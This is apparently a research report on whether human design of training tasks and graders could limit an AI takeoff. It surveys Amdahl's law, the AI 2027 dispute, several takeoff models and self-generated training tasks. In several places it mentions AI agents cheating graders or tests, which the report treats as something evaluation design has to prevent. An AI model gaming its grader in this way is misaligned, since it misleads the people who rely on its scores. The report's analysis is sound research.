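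Benjamin Jones cites his 2019 study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor as evidence on bottlenecks. They estimated θ in hundreds of scientific and technological fields from differences in the people working on each project. θ was below zero in every field and about −1 in the median field. That makes σ = 0.5 a reasonable starting point, but they measured how well strong team members make up for weak ones, not whether more coding or computing can make up for poor evaluation. Jones suggests estimating θ directly with experiments that vary the inputs to research tasks. For evaluation design, a laboratory could give similar research teams different supplies of fresh targets and compare their progress.

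He also explains why the human evaluation share might grow during a takeoff. Where a single mistake can ruin a result, researchers add verification tasks, which some mix of people and AI must carry out. A laboratory may therefore need more checking as it hands more of its research to AI. He adds that AI's ability to verify its own work could be critical, since it would reduce the need for costly human verification.

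### Testing the conditions for Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law applies to evaluation design if every step of progress needs it, people can't do it in advance, and no other work can replace it. The 1/*f* ceiling on speedup also requires a fixed supply of human evaluation. Each of these four conditions holds for only some parts of evaluation design.

A laboratory can test many changes on the same targets, so the number of targets it needs grows more slowly than the number of experiments. If a model repairs about 62% of 200 software faults, its score has a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points. If researchers try 100 worthless changes and pick the one with the highest score, that change will look about 8.6 points better than it is, assuming independent errors. With 1,000 changes, the exaggeration grows to about 11 points, but using 334 faults instead of 200 brings it back to 8.6. Ten times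 as many experiments therefore need only about 1.7 times as many targets.

Targets also become less useful as models improve, however few experiments a laboratory has run on them, and reusing them doesn't prevent this. So *f* should measure the evaluation design needed for each step of progress rather than each experiment, excluding work that later steps can reuse. If four of the ten days in the example are spent building environments that will last for years, only six days recur, and the ceiling rises from 10 to about 17.

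The derivation of Amdahl's law assumes that other research stops while people design targets. If people instead prepare the next round's targets during the current round, a round takes as long as the slower of the two activities. With *s* at 10, evaluation design takes ten days and everything else takes nine, so a round takes ten days. Research then runs ten times as fast as originally, compared with 5.3 times when the two activities alternate. The maximum speedup is still ten, because people are now designing targets all the time.

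A stockpile can push progress above the ceiling for a while. Suppose a laboratory has saved 20 batches of targets, one for each round, which took 200 days to make, and *s* then reaches 100. Research uses a batch every 0.9 days while people add one every ten. The stock lasts about 20 days, in which the laboratory completes 22 rounds, before it falls back to one round every ten days. The importance of the stockpile depends on how many rounds a takeoff needs. If 22 are enough to produce AI that can design its own targets, the ceiling never limits progress for long.

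However, builders can't finish calibrating stockpiled targets in advance, because the targets have to suit models that don't exist yet. They can prepare very hard tasks years ahead, such as unsolved problems in mathematics, but these are useless for training until a model sometimes solves them. Success criteria for unforeseen abilities are even harder to prepare. Stockpiling therefore works best for known kinds of work at a range of difficulties, and worst when a takeoff brings new kinds of work.

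Computing power can partly make up for a shortage of targets. Running a model many times on each task reduces the noise from the model's own randomness, but not the error from having only 200 tasks, which may not represent the work researchers care about. Extra runs therefore help less and less, which is how inputs behave when σ is below 1. They also can't fix a wrong success criterion. If the stored answer to the billing problem is 28 February and the customer wanted 1 March, extra runs only measure more precisely how often the model gives the wrong date.

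Better research judgment could also replace some evaluation, because a laboratory that chooses its experiments well needs fewer rounds to make the same progress. Amdahl's law limits the number of rounds in a year but not the progress made in each.

**Hiring more evaluators.** A laboratory could first reassign its own researchers to evaluation design once AI does their former work. In the low case of the earlier worked example, moving all of them would multiply the hours spent on evaluation design by more than ten. In the high case, where evaluation design already takes more hours than all other human research, the same move would less than double those hours.

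Doubling the hours spent on evaluation design doesn't double the number of sound targets. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that two research teams may do the same work twice, and a second copy of an idea is almost worthless. Extra researchers help only if they can divide the research into different useful tasks and recombine the results. Evaluators can write bug-fixing tasks separately, but deciding what a new generation of agents should be able to do is hard to divide because the people deciding have to agree. If ten times as many evaluators produced only about three times as many useful targets, the ceiling in the example would rise from 10 to about 32 rather than to 100. The same constraint applies to AI researchers, so *s* will be far below a million even with a million copies of a model.

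Some of the work has a minimum duration that hiring can't shorten. If two of the ten days are spent waiting for a person to finish a timed task, the ceiling stays at 50 no matter how many people the laboratory employs. The strict form of Amdahl's law is probably too pessimistic for task writing, since a laboratory can stockpile tasks, reuse them and hire more writers. It fits better where research has to wait for a particular person's decision or for an event with a fixed length.

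### The dispute over *AI 2027*

The most direct argument about Amdahl's law and takeoff concerns *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progress accelerates until it produces superintelligence in December 2027. Its supporting analysis, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), estimates a multiplier for how much AI would speed up improvements in AI software at each of four milestones. The multiplier compares progress with AI assistance to progress by people alone, without large increases in computing power.

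| Milestone | Short definition | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Does the coding in AI research as well as the best human coder, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Does the same for the whole job of the best human AI researcher | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Is vastly better at AI research than the best human | 250 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Is vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task | 2,000 |

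*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a post from the online discussion that followed, disputed the larger multipliers because they require AI to accelerate almost every detail of the research process. By Amdahl's law, a 2,000-fold speed-up allows at most 0.05% of the original work to remain at human speed, which is less than one hour in a person's working year. The post listed many activities besides running experiments, including designing evaluations, and argued that some would be harder to automate than others. For example, if a laboratory can't judge how well a model does subjective tasks, it isn't clear how the laboratory could quickly improve the model at them, however much of its other work it has automated.

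The scenario anticipated part of this objection. It considers an AI that is superb at choosing experiments but doesn't speed up running them, which takes half of researchers' time. Progress could still more than double, because researchers would learn more from each experiment. In the formula, this multiplies *S* by the gain in progress per round. If *f* is 0.1, *s* is 100 and each round achieves three times as much, progress runs about 28 times as fast, well above Amdahl's ceiling of ten. The post accepts that this can happen when two factors multiply each other, but replies that AI research consists of many different activities, and that better choices won't compensate for every slow one.

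Ryan Greenblatt, a commenter who did not co-write the scenario, gave a more damaging reply. He argued that each milestone depends on the AI's *weakest* relevant capability. A superhuman AI researcher has to outperform human researchers at every task, including whichever one would otherwise be the bottleneck. If people are slow at designing evaluations and AI is not yet better at it, the milestone has not been reached. Once it has been reached, no human task holds the process back, so *f* is zero by definition.

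*Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"* accepts this and withdraws the original post's claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each milestone. The original post had taken "AI researcher" to mean someone with that job title, and assumed that other people did much of the work of making better models. The milestones are harder to reach on the broader definition, so the update considers allowing more time for them, and the remaining disagreement is about when they will be reached.

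Greenblatt's reply is correct as a matter of definition, but it doesn't show that AI will be able to design evaluations soon. It also leaves some doubt about which evaluation work the milestones include. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the forecast, said in the same discussion that the milestones cover everything researchers and engineers at leading companies currently do to improve AI's research abilities, but that he would treat data collection separately. Outside contractors write many training tasks, and a company could count that work as either research or data collection. If it counts as data collection, a system could qualify as a superhuman AI researcher while its developer still waited for people to write targets.

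Kokotajlo and Lifland allow for such difficulties before the milestones. They give a 25% chance that, once superhuman coders exist, the remaining obstacle to a superhuman AI researcher is designing, building and testing new training environments. They guess this would take human engineers one to four years. They also note that correct answers are hard to obtain for tasks such as predicting the most promising research directions, which could be "a huge conceptual blocker". Their median forecast for the time between the two milestones is much shorter, at about four months, because they expect the superhuman coders to speed up the work.

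Amdahl's law still applies to that expectation, since a superhuman coder automates only part of research. Kokotajlo and Lifland say that a hundredfold speed-up in coding would produce a much smaller overall speed-up, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments, interpret them and decide what to try next. They get their multiplier of 5 by adding up several separate effects. Under Amdahl's law alone, that multiplier would mean that about 19% of the original work stayed at human speed.

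Evaluation design would be only part of that 19%, which also includes everything else that coding doesn't speed up. Suppose evaluation design takes 10% of the original time, waiting for experiments takes another 10%, and the rest becomes 100 times as fast. Research then runs 4.8 times as fast. Removing evaluation design would raise this to 9.3 times, but if there were no wait for experiments, removing evaluation design would raise it to more than 100 times. A model that treats evaluation design as the only slow activity will therefore overstate the speedup from automating it.

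In the discussion, Lifland also considered how unevenly AI will automate research. He expects long coding projects to be almost as hard to automate as work with no clear test, even though tests can check the finished code. When a project takes people months, the final test gives little information about whether each intermediate step was a good one, and the project's goals are often vague. He therefore expects AI to master both kinds of work at around the same time. If he is right, poor graders would delay the superhuman coder itself, rather than leave evaluation design as one slow human task among many fast ones, which is the situation Amdahl's law describes.

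A modeller can represent evaluation design either as extra time before a milestone or as a limit on speed. Until a system can design evaluations as well as people do, the formula for the speed-up should include the human evaluation share. After that, the share should drop out, except for any waiting that skill can't remove, such as waiting for a customer to decide when a bill is due. A model counts the same difficulty twice if it delays the milestone because evaluation is hard to automate and then applies the full human evaluation share after the milestone.

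## Where existing takeoff models place evaluation design

The main published takeoff models have no variable for evaluation design, so a reader has to infer where it fits. In the example of the billing fault, the hours an engineer spends writing tests are research labour, and the finished task is training data. Deciding that coding agents should learn to handle dates falls under what AI researchers call research taste, the ability to judge which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. Checking whether an agent's repair works counts as verification effort.

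A modeller can count evaluation design under any of these variables, and the choice affects the forecast because each one enters the equations at a different point. A simple way to check a model is to hold human evaluation design fixed, let everything else grow, and see whether the result still holds.

### Evaluation design as research labour

Cunningham and colleagues describe Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centric framework as an early formal model of takeoff. In that framework, AI takes over more tasks as the computing power used to train it grows, and people do whatever AI can't yet do. Evaluation design is part of this human work, but the framework doesn't distinguish it from coding or running experiments. A modeller who expects evaluation design to stay human for longer would have to put it among the last tasks that AI takes over.

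Daniel Eth and Davidson's 2025 model starts later, when AI can already do all AI research. Cunningham and Shetty (2026) explain in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* that the remaining limit in models of this kind is the cost of running the AI researchers. Progress lowers that cost, so the same chips can run a larger workforce, which makes further progress.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, write out this feedback loop as an equation:

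d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1 − β) × *W*^λ

Here *A* is the quality of AI software and *W* is the research workforce. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find, and λ measures how much a larger workforce helps. After full automation, *W* grows in proportion to *A*, so the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *A*^(λ − β). Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, which means *r* = λ/β is above 1.

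Chan and colleagues take their estimates of *r* from an earlier study of three areas of AI research. The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, but in two of the three areas the 90% interval extends below 1. On average, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast within about a year and a half, provided *r* stays the same and no other bottleneck appears.

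Suppose that AI does everything except evaluation design, and that the number of human evaluators stays fixed. If σ is 1 in the previous section's formula, progress accelerates only when *r* × (1 − *f*) is above 1. With the average values, *r* is about 1.39, so a human evaluation share above 28% prevents acceleration. The threshold is 17% if *r* is 1.2 and 47% if it is 1.9. The shares of working hours in the earlier worked example ran from 10% to 54%, which extends below and above all three thresholds, so they don't show whether progress would accelerate.

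Acceleration is more limited if σ is 0.5. With *f* at 10%, progress speeds up only until the rest of the workforce has grown about 3.5-fold. It then slows down because the fixed number of evaluators increasingly holds research back as other work becomes abundant. Full automation and automation of everything except evaluation design can therefore lead to opposite forecasts.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two kinds of progress that simpler models combine. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can perform, and efficiency is how much research it produces on those tasks per unit of computing. Without this distinction, a model implies that enough first-year computing students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, a leading figure in the development of OpenAI's GPT models. As long as AI can't design evaluations, greater efficiency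 only adds AI labor to other tasks, and removing the evaluation bottleneck requires a gain in capability.

### Evaluation design as research taste

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published a newer model in December 2025 that treats coding and research taste as separate skills. Faster coding helps a laboratory run experiments, and better taste helps it choose them and learn from the results.

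Deciding which abilities to target fits under taste, but writing a grader that agents can't cheat fits less well. Excellent taste can make up for having few experiments, but not for a faulty grader, because the laboratory would draw the wrong conclusions even from well-chosen experiments. A modeller who uses taste as the variable should therefore account separately for building and checking graders.

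### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep speeding up even if outside inputs, such as human labour and computing power, stopped growing. They start with algorithmic efficiency, *A*, which doubles when researchers can reach the same capabilities with half the training computation.

Two feedback loops affect how quickly researchers find further improvements. One runs directly from the current level of efficiency, since past discoveries can make the next one easier or harder. The other runs through AI capabilities: more efficient training produces more capable AI, which then helps with research. Cunningham and colleagues' condition for self-sustaining acceleration can be written as:

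*u* + *v* × *w* > 1

- *u* is the percentage by which the flow of new improvements rises when efficiency rises by 1%, with AI capabilities held fixed.
- *v* is the percentage by which that flow rises when capabilities rise by 1%.
- *w* is the percentage by which capabilities rise when efficiency rises by 1%.

If *u* is 0.4, *v* is 0.25 and *w* is 2, the total is 0.9. A 1% rise in efficiency then adds only 0.9% to the flow of improvements, so the growth rate falls. If *v* rises to 0.35, the total becomes 1.1 and growth accelerates. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, *u* is well below 1, which is why steady progress there has needed more and more researchers.

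The paper doesn't model evaluation design as a separate input. In the fuller version of its model, algorithmic improvements come from human labour, AI capabilities, and computing power for experiments and for running AI researchers. Capabilities come from algorithms, training computation and data. Human evaluators would count as labour, and the paper mentions reinforcement-learning environments in its discussion of data.

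Because the definition holds human labour fixed, the condition already applies to a laboratory whose pool of human evaluators doesn't grow. But scarce evaluation can weaken either part of the second loop. If people can't check AI-generated research fast enough, extra capability helps research less, and *v* falls. If the laboratory lacks good training targets, better algorithms improve capabilities less, and *w* falls. In the example, a fall in *v* from 0.35 to 0.25 would end the acceleration. A model's assumptions about how *v* and *w* change as AI labour becomes abundant can therefore affect whether it predicts acceleration.

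Treating targets as data makes the shortage look easier to solve. In another version of the model, more capable AI earns more money, which pays for more data and computing, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that the flow of new data grows one-for-one with output. This assumption would be optimistic for human-made targets, since environment sellers told Barber and Denain that quality control limited their production even though buyers wanted more. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that laboratories are only beginning to learn how to build better environments, and that AI could help design them.

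### Acceleration in narrow or broad capabilities

A shortage of targets may affect some abilities much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate *narrow* capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from *broad* capabilities, which matter for the wider economy. Only narrow capabilities are part of the loop that speeds up research. An AI system could become very good at making training cheaper while its ability to run a business improved slowly.

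The condition for broad capabilities to accelerate as well includes another term, which measures how their response to better algorithms changes as algorithms improve. Suppose the research loop has a total strength of 1.2, so algorithmic efficiency accelerates. If each 1% rise in efficiency also weakens the response of broad capabilities by 0.3%, the total for broad capabilities is 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, which is too low for them to accelerate.

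Scarce human evaluation could easily produce this split. A program can measure how long training takes or how much memory it uses, and the same program can grade thousands of experiments. But an experienced manager may need months to find out whether a system gives good business advice. Chan and colleagues make a similar distinction between AI research, where agents can test changes quickly, and fields such as biology, where feedback may be slower, noisier or more expensive.

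The division isn't strict. Cunningham and colleagues expect easily checked tasks to include much of mathematics and coding, which have real economic value. They also suggest that a system that only optimizes benchmark scores might discover a way for models to learn from very few examples during use. This could turn narrow progress into broad progress and would reduce the number of targets needed for each new skill.

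### When one part of an algorithm improves and another doesn't

Even narrow progress can stall. Cunningham and colleagues consider a training system with two necessary processes, whose efficiencies are *A*₁ and *A*₂. AI helps researchers improve only the second. If the computing costs of the two processes add up, overall efficiency is given by:

1/*A* = 1/*A*₁ + 1/*A*₂

With *A*₁ fixed at 1, the results are:

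| *A*₂ | Overall efficiency, *A* | Improvement since the start | Effect on *A* of raising *A*₂ by another 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | None | 0.50% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 1.8 times | 0.09% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 1.98 times | 0.01% |

This has the same form as Amdahl's law, but the fixed part is a computing cost instead of research time. Progress speeds up while the two costs are comparable, then nearly stops once the cost that isn't fixed becomes negligible. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt". A spurt can also end because the part AI improves reaches a natural limit. For example, if the code that runs on the chips achieves 50% of its maximum efficiency, its efficiency can only double.

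In practice, people would probably keep improving the first process. Overall efficiency would then eventually grow at the same rate as *A*₁, so growth would be capped, in the sense used earlier, rather than halted.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with work that is easy to check, such as making models run faster, than with work that is hard to check, such as designing new model architectures. But work can be hard to check without requiring much human effort. The only reliable test of an architecture, for example, may be a large training run, which needs a great deal of computing but little evaluation design. The two-process case therefore supports a human evaluation bottleneck only if the slow process is slow because people have to define or judge success.

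### Is the loop strong enough yet?

To compare the condition with data, Cunningham and colleagues combine people, AI researchers and computing for experiments into a single quantity called research effort. Rearranging the condition gives a product of three numbers, which has to exceed 1:

- **The return to research**, estimated as the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both triple every year, so this number is 1.
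- **The response of capabilities to algorithmic efficiency.** They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and estimate this number at about 6.5.
- **The response of research effort to capabilities**, for which they have almost no direct evidence.

The last number must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each additional point on the index must increase research effort by more than about 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 would have to raise Anthropic's research productivity by that much.

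The paper estimates the actual gain with a rough calculation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet appeared in February 2025, when studies had not conclusively shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a survey published with another recent model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, below the 15% threshold.

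The 9% figure is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated, and they note that labour is only part of research effort. If labour accounted for a third of that effort, a simple calculation would reduce the gain to about 3% per point. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would give 2% to 4% per point even if research effort were all labour.

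The threshold is also uncertain. The table varies one growth rate at a time, using two other estimates of algorithmic progress listed in the paper and one invented figure for research effort.

| Growth per year | Research gain needed per index point |
|---|---|
| Efficiency and effort both triple (the paper's assumption) | 15% |
| Efficiency grows 3.5-fold | 13% |
| Efficiency grows tenfold | 7% |
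| Efficiency triples, effort grows sixfold (invented) | 25% |

The tenfold estimate would put the threshold below 9%, which would reverse the conclusion. Faster growth in effort would raise the threshold, and the calibration doesn't include the growth OpenAI reported in July 2026, when it said the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

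Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who co-wrote the paper, call its calibration "very loose" in an informal note for METR. They say the most uncertain link is how much improvements in AI speed up algorithmic progress, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The paper says the research gain per index point appears to be increasing. Chan and colleagues likewise conclude that AI hasn't reached the threshold but that newer systems are probably getting closer to it.

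The calibration provides little evidence about evaluation design. It draws on years in which research staff and computing grew at similar rates, so a fixed supply of human evaluators never had to serve a much larger AI workforce. The capability index also depends on existing benchmarks, so an ability that nobody has learned to measure doesn't raise the score, even if it would help with research.

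### Evaluation as a loss or delay in the loop

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* comes closer to giving evaluation its own term. Its model includes "operational closure", the fraction of AI's potential contribution to research that survives evaluation, integration and the rest of the development pipeline. The model's reproduction number is this fraction times the potential gain, divided by the rate at which research gets harder. If the number is above 1, improvements compound from one development cycle to the next.

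Suppose the potential gain is twice the rate at which research gets harder. If 80% of the gain survives, the reproduction number is 1.6. If evaluation and other obstacles reduce the surviving share to 40%, the reproduction number falls to 0.8 and improvements die out. In the model, the share can fall as AI produces more work, because human review can become overloaded. People can remain heavily involved without lowering the share, as long as they evaluate and integrate results efficiently.

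Delays from slow evaluation matter most when research is very fast, because the main limit is then the wait for improvements to be built into a better model. With a reproduction number of 1.5, the effect of an initial improvement can grow at most 1.5-fold per cycle, which is about fivefold a year with three-month cycles and 2.25-fold with six-month cycles.

This framework helps modellers study human evaluation because it separates rejected work from slow approval. But operational closure also covers other problems, such as shortages of computing power for experiments and failures to integrate results. A modeller would need to know how much of the loss comes from evaluation before treating the whole fraction as a measure of human evaluation design.

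### What happens when AI works on one fixed target

Cunningham and Shetty compare AI research to picking apples, where each apple is a possible improvement, such as a faster way to run part of a program. They compare an AI agent to a robot that quickly picks the apples it can reach but never gets those at the top of the tree.

Their equation tracks the share of improvements still undiscovered:

Share remaining = *q* × e^(−*m* − *n*) + (1 − *q*) × e^(−*m*)

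Here *q* is the share of improvements within the agent's reach, *m* is human effort, and *n* is agent effort, with each effort adjusted for how fast it finds improvements. People can eventually find every improvement, but agents reduce only the first part of the sum.

Suppose agents can reach 60% of the improvements and people do no work. If each round of agent effort finds half of the reachable improvements that remain, the first round finds 30% of the total, the second 15%, and the third 7.5%. More rounds will never find the 40% that agents can't reach. A laboratory should therefore spend on agents first, then on people once another dollar of agent work finds fewer improvements than a dollar of human work would.

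In the apple-picking model, each new generation of agents produces a jump in progress, after which human progress resumes at its previous percentage rate. In the usual models, by contrast, better AI permanently speeds up research. Cunningham and Shetty put the jump that agents could achieve in early 2026 at about a week of professional work in one passage and about a month in another. They stress that running the same agent twice doesn't double the gain.

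One practical example is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy in as little time as possible. Since May 2024, contestants have cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes over 77 successive records. One human invention, a training method called Muon, reduced the time by 21%. Of two contributions credited to AI, one replaced slow loops with faster library functions, for a gain of about 1.2%, and the other combined two operations on the chip, for a gain of about 0.9%.

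METR (2026) used the contest to estimate that each further 1% gain takes very roughly $2,500 of human labour. At that rate, the two AI contributions would be worth about $3,000 and $2,250. METR also proposes a measure called the expenditure horizon, the budget at which people become more cost-effective than agents. The Decoder points out in *METR introduces a new metric* that the study measures AI working alone, whereas researchers typically use it as a tool. The combined return could fall more slowly if people choose good moments to bring in agents.

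If AI soon exhausts the easy improvements on one target, new targets could keep it productive. The apple-picking model leaves out new targets because it describes a single tree. A modeller could add trees at the rate people create sound targets. Progress by agents would then depend on that rate until better agents could make the harder improvements on the old targets.

The speedrun is also a reason not to overestimate that dependence. One simple success criterion supported a 32-fold reduction in training time, and Muon proved useful for much larger models too. Unlike a fixed set of exam questions, an open-ended score such as time doesn't saturate at 100%. Some parts of AI research may therefore need very little evaluation design for each unit of progress.

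But a simple score can also improve by chance. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent try about 700 changes to a small model's training over two days. About 20 of them helped, and together reduced the time to reach GPT-2's performance by roughly 11%. Karpathy said the improvements were real, but the successful changes included new random seeds, which alter the arbitrary numbers used in training. A lucky seed can improve a score without improving the method, so somebody has to check that the gains recur in new runs.

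Cunningham and Shetty also describe how AI could keep improving without new human targets. If agents' discoveries improve the next generation of agents enough, each generation reaches more of the tree than the last one did. Every doubling of METR's time horizon would have to cause more than one doubling in the next generation. Whether this happens depends on how many undiscovered improvements are relatively easy. Cunningham and Shetty suspect that there are fewer of these in the early, large-scale stage of training, because testing a change at full scale is expensive.

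### Can fast automation overcome the bottleneck?

Chan and colleagues reply most directly to the idea that slow tasks would hold back a takeoff. They argue that hard-to-automate tasks wouldn't necessarily stop an intelligence explosion if automation moves fast enough, though they call the evidence for this claim "indirect".

The claim rests on a model from Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, which shares two authors with the paper by Chan and colleagues. The model has two feedback loops. In the first, improvements in one research sector, such as software or hardware, make research in the others more productive. In the second, which is economic, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

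In one simulation, Davidson and colleagues automate all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Growth reaches a mathematical singularity, where it becomes infinite, within six years. Real growth can't become infinite, so the result describes a powerful acceleration that would eventually run into limits outside the model. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, an informal account of related work, puts the chance that the software loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50%. It gives about 65% for the loop through chip technology and about 80% for the loop through chip production.

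The six-year simulation can't show whether human evaluation design would be a bottleneck, because fully automated software research already includes AI doing that work. Davidson and colleagues also consider bottlenecks directly and find that they don't overturn the result if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. That finding is conditional on fast automation, so it gives no reason to expect that AI will learn to write sound graders or settle success criteria at the required speed.

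The formula from the previous section gives one estimate of "fast enough." If the amount of human labor on each remaining task stays fixed, AI would have to take over half of the remaining human work each year for Amdahl's ceiling to double annually. If people can move freely to the tasks that remain, 29% a year is enough, because more people work on each one.

The cap could keep rising if a laboratory automated writing tests one year and finding ways to cheat them the next, while people concentrated on choosing success criteria. But if 1% of the original work must always be done by people, the maximum speed-up is 100-fold under Amdahl's law, or 10,000-fold if everyone can usefully move to that last task. The 10,000-fold figure is almost certainly unrealistic for choosing success criteria, because adding people can make agreement harder.

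Chan and colleagues acknowledge that researchers lack data on which tasks will remain hard to automate and how much those tasks might constrain progress. A model of evaluation design would need separate estimates for writing tasks, grading, and choosing success criteria, because automating task writing quickly would not remove a bottleneck in choosing the criteria.

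## Estimating how far AI can write tasks and training environments

AI systems can already produce tens of thousands of software-repair tasks. To include this in a takeoff model, a modeller needs to know how many of those tasks are worth training on and how much human work each one still takes.

### Breaking software that works

A software project that passes its own tests is a convenient source of tasks. In the billing library from the first section, a model could delete the lines that handle short months, run the tests, and keep the damaged version as a task if a test now fails. The original code proves that a repair exists, and the tests can grade attempts. A program can also search a project's history for a change that fixed a bug, restore the code from before that change, and grade repairs with tests that failed before the change and passed after it.

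*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) lists several collections of such tasks. SWE-Gym has 2,400 hand-curated tasks from 11 projects. R2E-Gym has more than 8,000 tasks built from past code changes, with machine-written tests and descriptions. SWE-rebench has over 21,000 tasks extracted from the code-sharing site GitHub, and SWE-smith has 50,000 tasks made by creating new faults in 128 projects.

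Wei and colleagues' own system leaves even less for people to do. It gives a language model a project with its supporting software installed, but doesn't tell the model how to run the tests or even which programming language the project uses. The model has to work these out and write a script that runs the tests and a program that reads the results. It then damages the code and removes or weakens the tests that would expose the damage. The same model, in a second role, tries to repair the code, with the original versions of those tests as its only description of what the code should do.

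Before a task reaches the solver, automatic checks confirm that enough tests passed before the damage and that enough fail after it. Another check restores each damaged file separately. If no failing test then passes, that file did not contribute to the fault, and the system rejects the task. To prevent cheating, the system deletes the project's history, which contains the answer, and restores the original tests before grading. When the solver fails, its faulty repair can become the starting point for a new task.

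After 150 training steps on generated tasks, a model with 32 billion parameters had gained 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro. It stayed ahead of an identical model that trained on the same projects with human-written or human-selected bug descriptions and tests. Wei and colleagues estimate the noise in such comparisons at about two points on SWE-bench Verified, so the 10.4-point gain is much larger than the noise. For this kind of work, generated tasks were at least as useful as human ones.

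The instructions for damaging the code also mattered. When Wei and colleagues just asked for bugs, the model made one-line changes from which the solver learned little. Asking it to delete whole sections of code worked better, and mixing deletions with reversals of past changes worked best. The best tasks therefore drew on faults that human programmers had found and fixed.

### Building a simulated workplace

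Office work rarely comes with a test suite, so a generator has to build a simulated workplace as well as the tasks. For a billing clerk's job, a model could write a small billing program, fill its database with invented customers and invoices, and write requests that each require a change to the database. Working backwards is one way to make sure a request is possible. For example, a script first cancels an invoice and issues a new one, and the model then writes a request for those changes. The grader compares the database the agent leaves behind with the one the script produced.

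Parts of this process already work. SWE-smith creates both the faults and a runnable environment for each project. *SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related system, CalibForge, which revises command-line tasks until different models disagree on them, or until a strong model passes and a weak one fails. This adjusts the difficulty without a person having to guess it.

But systems that generate their own tasks usually start with an environment that already exists. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains one model to write multi-step search questions and another to answer them, without any human-written questions, but both models depend on an external search environment. Wei and colleagues justify relying on existing material by arguing that a person who could interact only with the Python programming language might learn all its intricacies, but would never learn what real software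 projects contain. Similarly, an invented billing office contains only the customers, disputes and mistakes that its generator wrote into it. Laboratories have already had a cruder version of this problem: one of Barber and Denain's interviewees complained about buggy websites written by AI.

### Setter-solver training

In setter-solver training, one model writes problems and another, often a copy of it, tries to solve them. The solver earns a reward for correct answers, and the setter earns one for problems the solver gets right only some of the time. As the solver improves, the setter stops earning rewards for old problems, so it has to write harder ones.

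*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used this method without any human-written problems. The setter writes a short program and an input, and a computer runs the program to get the output. The solver sees only part of the three and has to work out the rest, for example by predicting the output or finding an input that would produce it. Because the computer calculates the output, the stored answer is correct even if the setter couldn't have solved the problem.

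The setter's reward is one minus the solver's success rate, but it is zero if the solver always succeeds or always fails. A problem that the solver gets right once in eight attempts gives a reward of 0.875, and one it gets right seven times gives 0.125. Coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points, so larger models benefited more. Although the training problems were all about code, the 7-billion-parameter coding model also improved by 15.2 points on mathematics tests.

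Most questions don't have an answer that a computer can calculate. In *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), the solver answers each question several times, and its most common answer is treated as correct. The setter, which writes the questions, is rewarded most when the solver's answers are evenly split. One model with 4 billion parameters gained 6.5 points on mathematics tests and 7.5 on general reasoning. According to the scores on the project page, however, nearly half of that model's overall improvement appeared even with a setter that had not been trained to write problems.

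Liang and colleagues combined setter-solver training with software repair. They started with 101 real software issues and added a third model, the teacher, to attempt tasks that the solver couldn't reliably do. If the solver failed every time but the teacher succeeded in at least half its attempts, the solver first trained on the teacher's repairs. It then practised on tasks that it now solved sometimes, but less often than the teacher did. Over three stages of training, the solver's score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 27.7% to 31.7%, and its score on TerminalBench, a test of command-line work that it hadn't trained on, rose from 11.0% to 17.2%.

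The most advanced models have no stronger teacher, so Liang and colleagues also tried a teacher that was slightly weaker overall than the solver. The solver went from 195 to 208 correct repairs out of 688. This gain of 1.9 percentage points is not much more than the 1.3 points by which the original solver's scores typically varied between evaluations, so it is only weak evidence that frontier models could improve this way.

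### Whether the gains continue

Most of *R-Zero*'s gains came in the first round. Its project page gives the 4-billion-parameter model an overall score of 27.1 before training and 34.3, 34.9 and 34.6 after successive rounds. The 8-billion-parameter model kept improving slightly in the second and third rounds. In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) reran the method and found that performance peaked after two rounds and then declined.

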